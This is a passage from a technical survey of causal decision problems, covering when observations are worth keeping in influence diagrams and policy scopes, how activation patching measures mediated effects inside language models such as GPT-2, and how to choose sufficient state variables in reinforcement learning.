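1. For each outcome, find the ancestors that share a hidden common cause with that outcome.
2. Remove them from the graph as if nobody could set them, keeping the connections that ran through them.
3. Repeat until no outcome shares a hidden common cause with any of its own ancestors.

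The parents of the outcomes in the final graph are one set of variables that may be worth intervening on. Repeating the procedure after different interventions finds the other such sets. In the counterexample, the procedure keeps {X₃} and {X₂, X₃}, where X₂ is another cause of Y₁, and drops the option of not intervening.

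## What each of several decisions must observe, 2020–2026

When a policy sets several variables, each needs its own decision rule, and each rule can have its own observations. The test for a single decision isn't enough here, since an observation may look relevant only because another decision uses it, and a later decision can observe an earlier one.

### Deleting links one at a time

Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, describe a breeder who sells a pig after four months. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for a disease and decides whether to treat it. The test is unreliable, and a healthy pig sells for more. In a traditional influence diagram, each decision may use all earlier observations and decisions. The third decision then depends on three test results and two treatment decisions, which have 32 combinations. A twelfth monthly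 decision would have 2²³, or about 8.4 million. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) gives this exponential growth as the reason for removing observations.

Nilsson and Lauritzen's rule removes links, the arrows from observations into decisions. It deletes the link from Z to X if Z has no open path to any part of the objective that X affects, given X and its other observations. The objective may have several parts, such as the sale price and the cost of each treatment. One repeats the rule on the smaller graph until no more links can be deleted.

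No deletion lowers the best expected outcome. When all the other rules are fixed at their best, they work like any other mechanism in the graph. That leaves a single decision, so the argument for one decision applies.

Deleting one link can make it possible to delete another. Suppose a teacher sets a student's homework in autumn and again in spring, and the exam score depends only on these two amounts and chance. The teacher knows which bus the student takes and, in spring, remembers the autumn homework. At first, the link from the bus to the autumn decision has to stay, because the spring rule may depend on the bus, so the bus could help to predict the spring homework and therefore the score. But the link from the bus to the spring decision can be deleted, because the bus has no open path to the score given both amounts of homework. Once that link is deleted, the bus no longer helps to predict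 the spring homework, so the autumn link can be deleted too.

The order of deletions doesn't affect the final graph. Working backward from the last decision is quickest, because each decision then needs only one visit. In an example with four decisions, Nilsson and Lauritzen deleted three links. The computation then had to handle at most four variables together, compared with six under a standard method.

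In the pig example, no link can be removed, because every past test and treatment is evidence about the pig's present health, which nobody observes directly. A breeder who keeps no records has to decide from the current test alone and may earn less as a result.

### When past rules don't matter

For a breeder without records, what a positive test means in the second month also depends on the rule used in the first. If that rule was to treat every pig, the disease is now rarer, so a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm than if the rule was to treat none. The best rule for each month therefore depends on the rule for the other. A breeder with full records knows whether this pig was treated, so it no longer matters which rule was used.

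A graph is soluble if past rules never matter in this way. The formal definition gives each decision an extra parent that stands for its decision rule. It then requires an order of the decisions in which, for each decision, the earlier rules have no open path to the parts of the objective that decision affects, given the decision and its observations.

In a soluble graph, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. The best rule for that decision is the same whatever the earlier rules are, so one can find it by treating all the earlier choices as random. That rule then becomes a fixed part of the graph, and the second-to-last decision becomes the last. Perfect memory guarantees solubility, and so does a memory that loses only what doesn't matter, like the student's bus.

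Without solubility, this shortcut isn't available. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) proves that finding the best policy is NP-complete even in some very simple graphs with limited memory, so no known method is always fast.

### A later decision that repairs the result

Nilsson and Lauritzen's rule is safe, but for two decades nobody knew whether another graph test could safely delete more links. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that none can if the graph is soluble and the observation isn't itself a decision. Under those conditions, if the rule keeps the link from Z to X, then Z is material for X in some model with that graph.

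Proving this requires building such a model, and the method for a single decision doesn't always work. For example, suppose Z is a fair coin. The first decision, X₁, observes Z, and a message M copies X₁. The second decision, X₂, observes Z, M and another variable, W. The method for one decision would set Y = 1 if X₂ matches Z, which is meant to require X₁ to copy Z so that X₂ can pass it on. But X₂ can copy Z directly whatever X₁ does, so Z is worth nothing to X₁.

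The remedy is to give X₂ an incentive to pass on the message. In a version of their example, U is a pair of fair coins, numbered 0 and 1, and W shows how coin M landed. X₂ must name one coin and state how it landed. It earns one point if the statement is right and another if the named coin's number equals Z.

If X₁ sees Z, it can set M to Z. W then shows the right coin, and X₂ always earns both points. If X₁ can't see Z, M equals Z only half the time. When it doesn't, X₂ does best to name coin Z and guess how it landed, which earns 1.5 points on average. Without Z, the best expected score is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so letting X₁ see Z adds 0.25 points.

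In larger graphs, the reason for passing on a message may depend on a third decision, which needs its own reason, and so on. Van Merwijk and colleagues arrange these reasons in a tree. Where two branches share a variable, they split it into copies, analyse each copy separately, and then combine the copies into a single variable that holds several values. Working backwards from the last decision, they show that each decision has to pass on what it receives.

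The paper applies the result to an AI system that repeatedly receives suggested actions from a person who knows more about the reward than it does. All the links from the suggestions to the system's decisions remain, so the suggestions can be material at every step.

### Choosing what to set as well as what to observe

In an influence diagram, the decision variables are fixed in advance. Lee and Bareinboim (2020) leave this choice open too. A policy scope lists the variables that a policy sets and, for each, the observations its rule may use. Variables not on the list keep their natural mechanisms.

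In the paper's first example, a policy can leave X₁ alone, set it to a constant, or set it using an observation, C. It can leave X₂ alone, set it to a constant, or set it using C, X₁ or both. The three options for X₁ and five for X₂ make 15 scopes.

One can picture a hospital like the earlier clinic, where physicians, but not managers, can see which of two conditions a patient has (U₂). The physicians choose the right treatment (X₂) if their protocol (X₁) suits the ward's equipment (C), which is normally true 80% of the time. With U₁ and U₂ as independent fair coins, and ε equal to 1 with probability 0.2, the equations are:

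- C = U₁
- X₁ = U₁ ⊕ ε
- X₂ = U₂ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ C
- Y = 1 if X₂ = U₂ or C = 1, and 0 otherwise

Setting both variables with every available observation gives a recovery rate of only 0.75, although it gives the managers the most control and the most information. Half the patients are in wards with C = 1, where everyone recovers. For the other half, a treatment chosen without knowing the condition is right half the time, so the overall recovery rate is ½ + ½ × ½.

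Leaving everything alone does better, at ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. Setting only the protocol, with the rule X₁ = C, reaches 1.0, because the physicians then always choose the right treatment. As in the clinic, a rule for the treatment would make no use of what the physicians know.

Lee and Bareinboim describe setting X₁ from C as the best policy here, but the constant X₁ = 0 also reaches 1.0, since the protocol matters only in wards with C = 0. A small change to the model makes the observation necessary. If C = 1 no longer guarantees recovery, the results are those in the last column:

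| The managers set | Y = 1 if X₂ = U₂ or C = 1 | Y = 1 only if X₂ = U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| X₁, to the best constant | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| X₁, using C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X₂, with any observations | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both, with every observation | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation*, give an example with continuous variables in which the observation is also necessary. U₁ and U₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, both C and X₁ equal U₁, and

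X₂ = U₂ exp(−(X₁ + C)²) and Y = U₂X₂ + C.

The rule X₁ = −C makes the exponential equal to 1, so X₂ = U₂ and the average of Y is ⅓. Setting X₁ to the best constant gives an average just under 0.25, and intervening on nothing gives about 0.15. Any rule that sets X₂ gives an average of 0, whatever it observes, because X₂ is then unrelated to U₂.

### What one decision makes redundant

Suppose the hospital's managers do set the treatment and can base it on C. They then gain nothing by observing the protocol, because it could affect recovery only through the treatment, which they now control. The protocol is also connected to recovery through U₁ and the equipment, but C blocks that path. If no rule uses the protocol, it has no causal path to recovery, so they gain nothing by setting it either.

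Six of the 15 scopes set X₂ and let its rule see C. All six have the same best result in every model with this graph, and the simplest sets X₂ from C alone. Lee and Bareinboim call a scope redundant if one can remove some of its decisions or observations without ever lowering its best result. Seven of the 15 scopes are not redundant. One sets X₁ from C, another sets X₂ from C, and the other five never beat the better of those two. Setting X₁ is better if the natural X₂ carries useful hidden information, and setting X₂ may be better if the natural X₂ is mostly noise.

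Bareinboim and colleagues compared four learners in simulations on this graph. Each learner tried policies from a different list of scopes. The average regret over 100 runs was:

| Scopes on the list | Number of scopes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The two that can be best | 2 | 49.6 |
| All that are not redundant | 7 | 195.0 |
| All | 15 | 1,134.8 |
| Set both, observe everything | 1 | 3,198.4 |

The last learner had only one scope to consider, but it didn't contain the best policy, so its regret kept growing. The others eventually found the best policy. Arsenyan and colleagues draw up the shortest list by brute force, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

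Setting an extra variable can't lower the best result if the new rule's observations can replace the information the natural mechanism used. Lee and Bareinboim check this by looking for an open path between the variable and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the variable. In the hospital, the hidden condition creates such a path between treatment and recovery, and observing C doesn't block it.

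Lee and Bareinboim also found that variables that normally come after the outcome can be worth setting and observing. Suppose a laboratory analyses a patient's blood sample only if the treatment has failed, so the result comes too late to help choose the treatment. If the hospital instead orders the analysis for everyone, the order no longer depends on the outcome, and the result can be ready before the treatment begins.

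### Earlier decisions as observations

At least one best policy is always deterministic, and under such a policy anyone who knows a decision's rule and its inputs can work out the decision. If the autumn homework depends only on last year's mark, a teacher who knows the rule and the mark doesn't need a record of that homework in spring. Lee and Bareinboim prove that replacing an earlier decision in a rule's list of observations with that decision's inputs never lowers the best achievable result.

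If the earlier decision wasn't based on anything, it needs no replacement. Van Merwijk and colleagues consider a graph with the arrows X₁ → X₂ → Y and X₁ → Y, where X₁ has no observations. Suppose X₁ is where someone hides a spare key and X₂ is where they later look for it. Nilsson and Lauritzen's rule keeps the link from X₁ to X₂, because the hiding place affects whether the search succeeds. The person would have to remember the place if they picked a new one at random each time. But if they always use the same flowerpot, they can find the key without remembering anything about the day they hid it, and no policy does better.

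This is why the completeness proof leaves out observations that are themselves decisions. Lee and Bareinboim handle this by counting a decision as known whenever everything its rule uses is known. The decision that could hide information then always counts as known, which blocks the path from it to the outcome.

### Fixing variables

Deleting links one at a time can also get stuck. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but can't contact each other. Both can see whether the flag on the town hall is up. The flag is relevant to each of them as long as the other might use it, so the deletion rule removes neither link. Yet they don't need the flag, because they could simply agree to meet at the same café every time. (The completeness proof doesn't cover this graph, which isn't soluble, since each friend's best choice depends on the other's rule.)

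In Lee and Bareinboim's general argument, the result of any policy is an average over the positions of the flag. Some position gives a result at least as good as that average, so both friends can act as though the flag were always in that position. Bareinboim and colleagues call this fixing the variable. The friends use an imagined value in their rules in place of the flag's actual position, and leave the flag itself alone.

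An imagined value can depend on something the decision-makers still observe. If the weather affects both the flag and which café is nicer, the friends can choose the best imagined flag position for each kind of weather, so they need to see the weather but not the flag.

The main example in the 2020 paper takes four steps and removes two observations. One can picture it as two cooks preparing a dinner, with the morning cook's decision labelled X₂ and the evening cook's X₁:

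- The morning cook sees which driver delivered the groceries (C₃) and chooses the starter (X₂).
- The evening cook sees the guest list (C₁) and the state of the kitchen (C₂) and chooses the main course (X₁).
- The state of the kitchen depends on the driver, the starter and the guest list.
- The guests' enjoyment (Y) depends on the guest list, the starter and the main course.

The deletion rule can't remove C₂, because the kitchen is evidence of which starter the guests will get. It can't remove C₃ either, because the driver affects the kitchen, which may affect the choice of main course. To see that both can go, write out the expected outcome:

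E[Y] = Σ P(c₃) π(x₂ | c₃) P(c₁) P(c₂ | c₁, c₃, x₂) π(x₁ | c₁, c₂) E[Y | c₁, do(x₁, x₂)],

where the sum runs over all values of the five variables. The last factor doesn't contain c₂ or c₃, so the kitchen and the driver matter only through the cooks' choices. The four steps are:

1. Fix C₃. If the dinner scores 6 on average when one driver comes and 8 when the other does, the cooks can get 8 every day by acting as though the second driver had come. For the evening cook, this means imagining a kitchen as that driver would have left it.
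2. Fix X₂. With only one driver to consider, the morning cook's rule always gives the same starter.
3. Fix C₂. For a given guest list, the imagined state of the kitchen is now just a random draw. The evening cook can replace it with whichever state leads to the best result for that guest list.
4. Simplify the rule for X₁. The evening cook does what the old rule prescribes for the actual guest list and the imagined kitchen. Since the imagined kitchen depends only on the guest list, so does the main course.

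The morning cook now makes the same starter every day, and the evening cook looks only at the guest list. No step lowered the expected outcome. The argument works for any policy, including the best one, so the cooks can ignore both the driver and the kitchen and still achieve the best expected outcome.

The general criterion divides the variables into the decisions in question, the observations to keep and the variables to fix. It requires an order of these variables that meets three conditions:

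1. Given the decisions and the observations to keep, the outcome has no open path to the rules behind the decisions.
2. Each observation to keep has no open path to any earlier rule or earlier variable to be fixed, given the earlier decisions and kept observations.
3. Each decision comes after everything its rule uses and before everything it affects.

One then fixes variables one by one, as in the example. If each decision's remaining observations are enough to determine the imagined values of the ones it has lost, the decision-maker can drop all of the latter at once. (The full version also allows for hidden variables, which one can fix at the start.)

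### Forgotten information

A person can infer a past decision only if they still know what it was based on. If they have forgotten, the decision may be their only evidence of what they knew when they made it.

Carey and colleagues study the simplest case. Let Z be a fair coin. The first decision, X₁, is made knowing Z, and the second, X₂, is made knowing only X₁. Y is 1 if X₂ matches Z and 0 otherwise. The best policy sets X₁ = Z and X₂ = X₁, which gives Y = 1 every time. If X₂ is made without knowing X₁, it can only be a guess, and the expected value of Y is 0.5. Remembering X₁ therefore raises the expected value of Y by 0.5, although X₁ affects Y only through X₂.

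People use this trick when they hear in the evening that rain is forecast and put an umbrella by the door. The umbrella's position doesn't keep them dry, but in the morning they can see from it whether to take the umbrella. Unlike the person with the spare key, they would do worse by always making the same first decision, because the umbrella's position would no longer show what the forecast was.

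The example shows that no graph test can justify dropping the memory of X₁. Earlier results had left this open. The completeness theorem of 2022 doesn't apply, since X₁ is a decision and the graph isn't soluble. The 2020 criterion doesn't justify dropping X₁ because its first condition fails, but that criterion is only known to be safe, so a better one might have succeeded.

Carey and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many such graphs. Every observation of every decision is material in some model with the graph if:

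1. Each decision has a causal path to Y.
2. Each observation has an open path to Y, given the decision that uses it and that decision's other observations.
3. For each decision X and each of its observations Z, the rule for X has an open path to Y, given all the decisions and observations except Z.

(In the third condition, a decision counts as known if everything its rule uses is known. If Z is itself a decision, anything that only the rule for Z uses counts as unknown.)

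The umbrella example meets the third condition. Someone who sees an umbrella by the door but missed the forecast can learn about the weather by finding out the rule for putting it there. Rain is likely if the rule was to put the umbrella out when rain was forecast, and unlikely if the rule was to put it out when no rain was forecast.

The proof again depends on building the right model, and here a model can fail because an earlier decision makes a later one's observation unnecessary. Suppose we want a model in which X₂ needs to observe Z. Let Z and U be fair coins, let W = Z ⊕ U, and let Y = 1 if X₂ matches U. X₁ observes Z and W, and X₂ observes Z and X₁. Then X₁ can be set to Z ⊕ W, which equals U, and X₂ can copy X₁ without observing Z.

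Carey and colleagues solve this by making the answer too long for X₁ to pass on. U becomes a pair of coins, W shows the coin whose number is Z, and X₂ has to name one of the coins and say how it landed. X₁ still has only two possible values. If X₂ sees Z, X₁ can pass on W, and X₂ is always right. If X₂ doesn't see Z, X₁ can't convey both which coin it saw and how that coin landed, so the best success rate is ¾. For longer paths, the proof uses longer strings of coins.

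### What is still unproved

The third condition of the 2024 theorem is, in effect, that the first condition of the 2020 criterion fails for every observation in the graph. If the theorem's other two conditions also hold, no graph test could drop any observation. Nobody has proved the same for the rest of the 2020 criterion, so the criterion may still keep some observations that are worthless in every model.

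Carey and colleagues tried to extend their proof and found that decisions can carry information on top of their own tasks. In one graph, the obvious model failed because the decision-maker could recover Z from another variable. Adding noise and removing Z from that variable solved the problem. The best expected outcome was then 10.99 when the decision-maker saw Z and 10.95 otherwise. But when they added two more decisions to the graph, those decisions could perform their own tasks and also jointly encode Z, so that the XOR of the two revealed it. A policy could then reach the maximum of 11 without observing Z. Carey and colleagues don't know whether a better model would make Z material in that graph or whether Z is immaterial there. Two years later, Bareinboim and colleagues still listed a complete test for scopes with observations as an open problem.

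Researchers have made more progress on the related question of how much a bad memory can reduce a decision-maker's payoff. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) start from a decision tree that specifies the order of events, the probabilities and what the decision-maker can tell apart at each point. They define the value of recall as the best expected payoff with perfect memory divided by the best without it, and look for the payoffs that make this ratio largest. If someone earns 1 for correctly saying how a fair coin landed, but has forgotten what they saw, the ratio is 1 ÷ ½ = 2.

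Berker and colleagues calculate the ratio in general by drawing a graph of conflicts between outcomes. Two outcomes conflict if reaching both would require different actions in situations that the forgetful decision-maker can't tell apart. Suppose there are five equally valuable and equally likely outcomes in a ring, and each conflicts with its two neighbours. A policy with perfect memory can secure all five, but one without it can secure at most two, since any three would include a pair of neighbours. The ratio is therefore 5/2. They prove that the value of recall is always the largest "fractional chromatic number" among a certain family of conflict graphs. This number is how many conflict-free groups it takes to cover all the outcomes, if fractions of groups can be counted.

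The value of perfect information, for someone who forgets nothing but hasn't seen everything, is always a whole number. Deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, while the same problem for the value of recall is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder. These results don't settle whether the 2020 criterion is complete, because they take the probabilities as given, whereas a test based on a causal graph has to work for any probabilities.

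## Mediated effects measured inside neural networks, 2020–2026

Anyone with a trained neural network's code has its complete causal graph, because each internal value is a fixed function of earlier ones. A researcher can run the network on a sentence, run it again with one word changed, and copy an internal value from the first run into the second. This computes Y(1, M(0)), the nested counterfactual that nobody can observe in a person. Researchers don't need to assume cross-world independence, because they can compute this counterfactual directly for each sentence.

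### Copying a value between runs

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this approach for language models, which predict the next word of a text. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a model from 2019. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find out which parts of the network carry this effect, they treated its neurons and attention heads as mediators. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's.)

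The method, now usually called activation patching, compares a "clean" prompt, A = 1, with an altered or "corrupted" one, A = 0. For a component M and an output measure Y, the full set of runs is:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the component's value, M(1). The output is Y(1, M(1)).
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save M(0). The output is Y(0, M(0)).
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's value with M(0) and let the later layers respond. The output is Y(1, M(0)).
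4. Run the corrupted prompt again, with M(1) copied in. The output is Y(0, M(1)).

There are two ways to estimate the component's effect:

- denoising: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- noising: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Averaged over many prompts, denoising gives the natural indirect effect as Pearl defined it, and noising gives the version that holds A at 1. Vig and colleagues used Pearl's version, keeping "nurse" in the prompt and copying in values from the run with "man". In another test, which changed "she" to "he", they found that ten of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 together had as much effect as all 144.

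### Why the two estimates differ

Noising has become the usual way of measuring a component's importance. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed in June 2026 that it can give very different answers from denoising. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)).

This is the same interaction that made up 0.20 of the effect in the homework example, where the two versions of the indirect effect were 0.30 and 0.10.

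Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, in which information can bypass any component because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. If x is the total before a layer of attention heads, the total afterwards is x plus the output of each head. When a researcher patches one head, x and the other heads' outputs still reach the later layers unchanged. In a study of people, x would be a recanting witness, so the indirect effect would be unidentified. Running the network twice identifies the effect but does not remove the interaction.

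The interaction arises because later layers respond nonlinearly to the total. Suppose the output is the square of the total, and that the component and its bypass each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is then 4 for the clean run, 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for each patched run. Noising gives 4 − 1 = 3 and denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is 2.

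Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of how far the component's value moves between the prompts, how far the bypass moves, and the maximum curvature of the later layers' response. If the later layers simply add the two contributions, the interaction is zero.

They call the denoising effect "pure" and say the noising effect includes interaction. That distinction depends on which prompt is labeled clean, because swapping the prompts' labels turns each estimate into the negative of the other. Both estimates measure the effect of the same component, but with the rest of the network in different states.

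### When either component is enough

Suppose two heads in the same layer, M₁ and M₂, both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one network, the answer is right (Y = 1) if either head outputs 1. In another, both must. The effects are:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noising one head | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising one head | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of one head with the rest | −1 | 1 |
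| Noising both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Noising both, minus the sum of noising each | 1 | −1 |

In the first network, noising M₁ alone changes nothing because M₂ still supplies the answer, and vice versa. Someone who noised the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although noising both destroys the answer. Denoising would reveal both heads in this network but neither in the second.

GPT-2 small has a milder case. Given a sentence about something that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the network should prefer endings above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored how strongly it did so, then replaced the outputs of two early processing blocks with their averages over prompts where the first year ended in 01. Replacing one block's output lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the other's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891,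 so the blocks partly compensate for each other.

### Rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both estimates, in models released between 2019 and 2024 from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlations were:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 0.996 |
| Choosing a name, with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt | 0.919 |
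| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.513 |
| Choosing a name, with new names in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |

Agreement was highest when the two prompts were most similar, as the limit on the interaction would suggest. It was as low as 0.15 for choosing a name in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the range of years in GPT-2 XL.

The name task comes from Kevin Wang and others, who worked out in 2023 how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Some, including the induction heads, help detect that John appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name movers attend less to John, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

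Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts had new names, none of them repeated. Y was the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Four of the heads show how far the estimates can diverge (with ranks among all 144 heads in brackets):

| Head | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover, layer 9, head 9 | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
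| Name mover, layer 9, head 6 | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| Induction, layer 5, head 5 | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | 1.06 |
| S-inhibition, layer 8, head 6 | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | 1.24 |

The name movers resemble the case where either component is enough. Copying in their clean output puts the right name into a run that lacked it, but removing that output from a clean run lowers the score only slightly, because other heads compensate. For the second name mover, removing the clean output even improves the score. The other two heads resemble the case where both components are needed. Information about which name is repeated doesn't help in a run on a corrupted prompt, because the name movers have neither Mary nor John to copy.

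Researchers often test methods for finding important components on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the right answer is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on these tests and still fail on a trained model.

### Patching several components

Measuring each head's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which other heads are responsible for that interaction. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the three main name movers, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction was close to zero. Four other backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, as substitutes for the name movers would, but the effects of three of them hardly changed.

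Whole groups of heads can interact too. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 alone lowered it by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact, but they push the network towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised. Finding every such interaction would mean testing all 2¹⁴⁴ sets of heads.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study what patching one component at a time leaves undetermined. Suppose head A feeds head B, so that b = a unless someone overwrites b, and both are 0 on the clean prompt. Compare two possible formulas for the output:

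- Y = a + b
- Y = a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term is zero when patching either A or B alone, because patching A makes b equal to a and patching B leaves a at 0. Only setting both can distinguish the formulas. With a = 1 and b = 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

To fix this, they measure B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A patched, and set B's output by hand in all four runs. They tried this on S-inhibition heads (A) and name movers (B) in GPT-2 small. In a typical case, patching A changed B's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest change in a typical case was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those changes were too close to numerical noise.

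This result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. An S-inhibition head works mainly by changing which name the name mover copies, and setting the name mover's output by hand blocks that route. Kadu and colleagues show that the effects of the two outputs are nearly additive once both outputs are fixed.

### Finding an abstract rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used patching to look for a rule inside small transformers they had trained. Each prompt gives an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, such as "cup tree tree", followed by two new words. The network has to complete the same pattern with the new words.

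Li and Webb wanted to find where the network represents the rule, separately from the words. They patched between prompts with different rules whose examples ended in the same word, such as "cup tree tree" and "tree cup tree". Because the last word is the same in both, any effect of patching at its position must come from how that word relates to the earlier ones. The effect was concentrated in one layer, mostly in three of its heads. Patching at the end of the whole prompt also had an effect, but Li and Webb did not count it as evidence of a rule because the words there differed between the prompts.

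In a second test, they took the average internal state at the example's third word under each rule. They then subtracted one average from the state and added the other, to see whether the network would switch rules. It almost never switched after training on 200 different examples, but always switched after training on 100,000. Networks also failed to switch if each word had appeared only as A or only as B during training. These networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, presumably by relying on which words go with which role.

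### What exact counterfactuals leave open

An effect measured by patching depends on the pair of prompts used. In the name task, one induction head ranks second of 144 heads under noising when the corrupted prompt has new names. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, that head and the other three induction heads fall outside the top 26. After the swap, both prompts still repeat a name, so these heads probably do much the same thing in each run. A component can be essential to a task and still have no mediated effect if its value is the same in both runs.

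The results also depend on which variables the researcher chooses. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of GPT-2 small's neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons reinforce one another. But part of the gap may come from their measure, the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she". Two neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of 3. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the output measure and the size of the patched component among the choices that affect patching results.

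Patching may also put the network in a state that no single input would produce, because a nested counterfactual combines values from two different inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared patched and natural states for three common intervention methods and found differences with all three. Such a difference is harmless for many purposes if it does not affect what the later layers compute, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

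Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A if any unit is active and as B otherwise. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, this addition works only by activating the third unit, so the test appears to succeed without using the network's normal mechanism.

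Li and Webb's second test also adds a difference between averages, so it could in principle mislead in the same way. They also have evidence from a test that does not alter the network's internal states. After training networks on words with fixed roles, they reversed the roles in the test prompts. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, the networks failed, as one would expect if they had learned the words' roles instead of the rule.

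## Which past variables the state must contain, 2023–2026

When someone makes a similar decision every day, the history they could consult keeps growing. Reinforcement learning methods usually replace it with a state, a summary of the past that keeps the same form from one decision to the next. In a board game, the current position can serve as the state. The designers of a pricing system or a health app have to choose the state from the data they record.

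A state is sufficient if, together with the current decision, it blocks every open path from older variables to future rewards (the parts of the objective still to come). Blackwell's principle then implies that some best rule uses only the state. Most learning methods also need the Markov property, which means that the state and the decision are enough to predict the next state. This property makes the graph soluble, so one can find a best rule by working backwards from the last decision.

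### Three mornings with a plant

Suppose someone waters a plant on three mornings. On morning t they check the soil's moisture, Mₜ, and choose an amount of water, Aₜ. In the evening they measure the day's growth, Rₜ. The arrows are:

- Mₜ → Rₜ and Aₜ → Rₜ
- Mₜ → Mₜ₊₁ and Aₜ → Mₜ₊₁

On the third morning, only R₃ is still to come. Its parents are M₃ and A₃, so M₃ blocks every path from the first two days. On the second morning, R₂ and R₃ are still to come, and M₁ and A₁ affect them only through M₂. The first day's growth, R₁, is connected to R₂ and R₃ only by forks at M₁ and A₁, and those paths also pass through M₂. The current moisture is therefore a sufficient state every morning.

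Now suppose that soggy soil damages the roots and the damage takes two days to show. This adds one delayed arrow, M₁ → R₃. The state must then be {M₁, M₂} on the second morning and {M₁, M₃} on the third. The second morning's state must include M₁ because the new path to R₃ avoids M₂, even though M₁ doesn't help predict that day's growth once M₂ is known. If the plant lives longer and the delayed arrow repeats every day, the state is the last three moisture readings. With ten possible readings, the number of states rises from 10 to 1,000.

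A hidden variable can make every short state insufficient, as in the example of the pig whose health nobody observes directly. Likewise, if nobody knows how fast the soil drains, every past watering and moisture reading is evidence about the drainage rate, so the state must include the whole history.

### Choosing a state from records

Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, ask which states work when a policy has to be learned from records of other people's decisions. They give three conditions on the graph:

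- **Nesting.** Each state draws only on the previous state, the previous decision and anything observed since. Once a state leaves a variable out, later states can't bring it back.
- **Memorylessness.** Given the current state, earlier states and decisions have no open path to the next period's relevant variables (its reward and anything new in its state).
- **No back door.** The state blocks every path that starts with an arrow into the decision and leads to a relevant variable in any later period.

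If these conditions and consistency hold, and every decision sometimes occurs in every state, the records identify the results of any policy that uses the state. The last condition has no counterpart in the test for a single decision. That test applies after a new rule has replaced the arrows into the decision, but the old arrows are still present in the records.

An invented example shows what can happen when a variable predicts the reward but is missing from the state. A shipping company charges a high or a low price each week, and customers book more when the price has just dropped. Weekly revenue is:

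| | After a high price | After a low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 8 | 8 |
| Low price | 11 | 6 |

Suppose the staff have been choosing prices by coin toss, so the average weekly revenue is 8.25. In their records, weeks with a low price average 8.5 and weeks with a high price average 8. A learner that ignores last week's price will therefore always charge the low price, but this will earn 6 a week instead of the predicted 8.5, because customers who see the low price every week don't regard it as a bargain. A learner whose state includes last week's price can find the best policy, which is to alternate the two prices and earn an average of 9.5.

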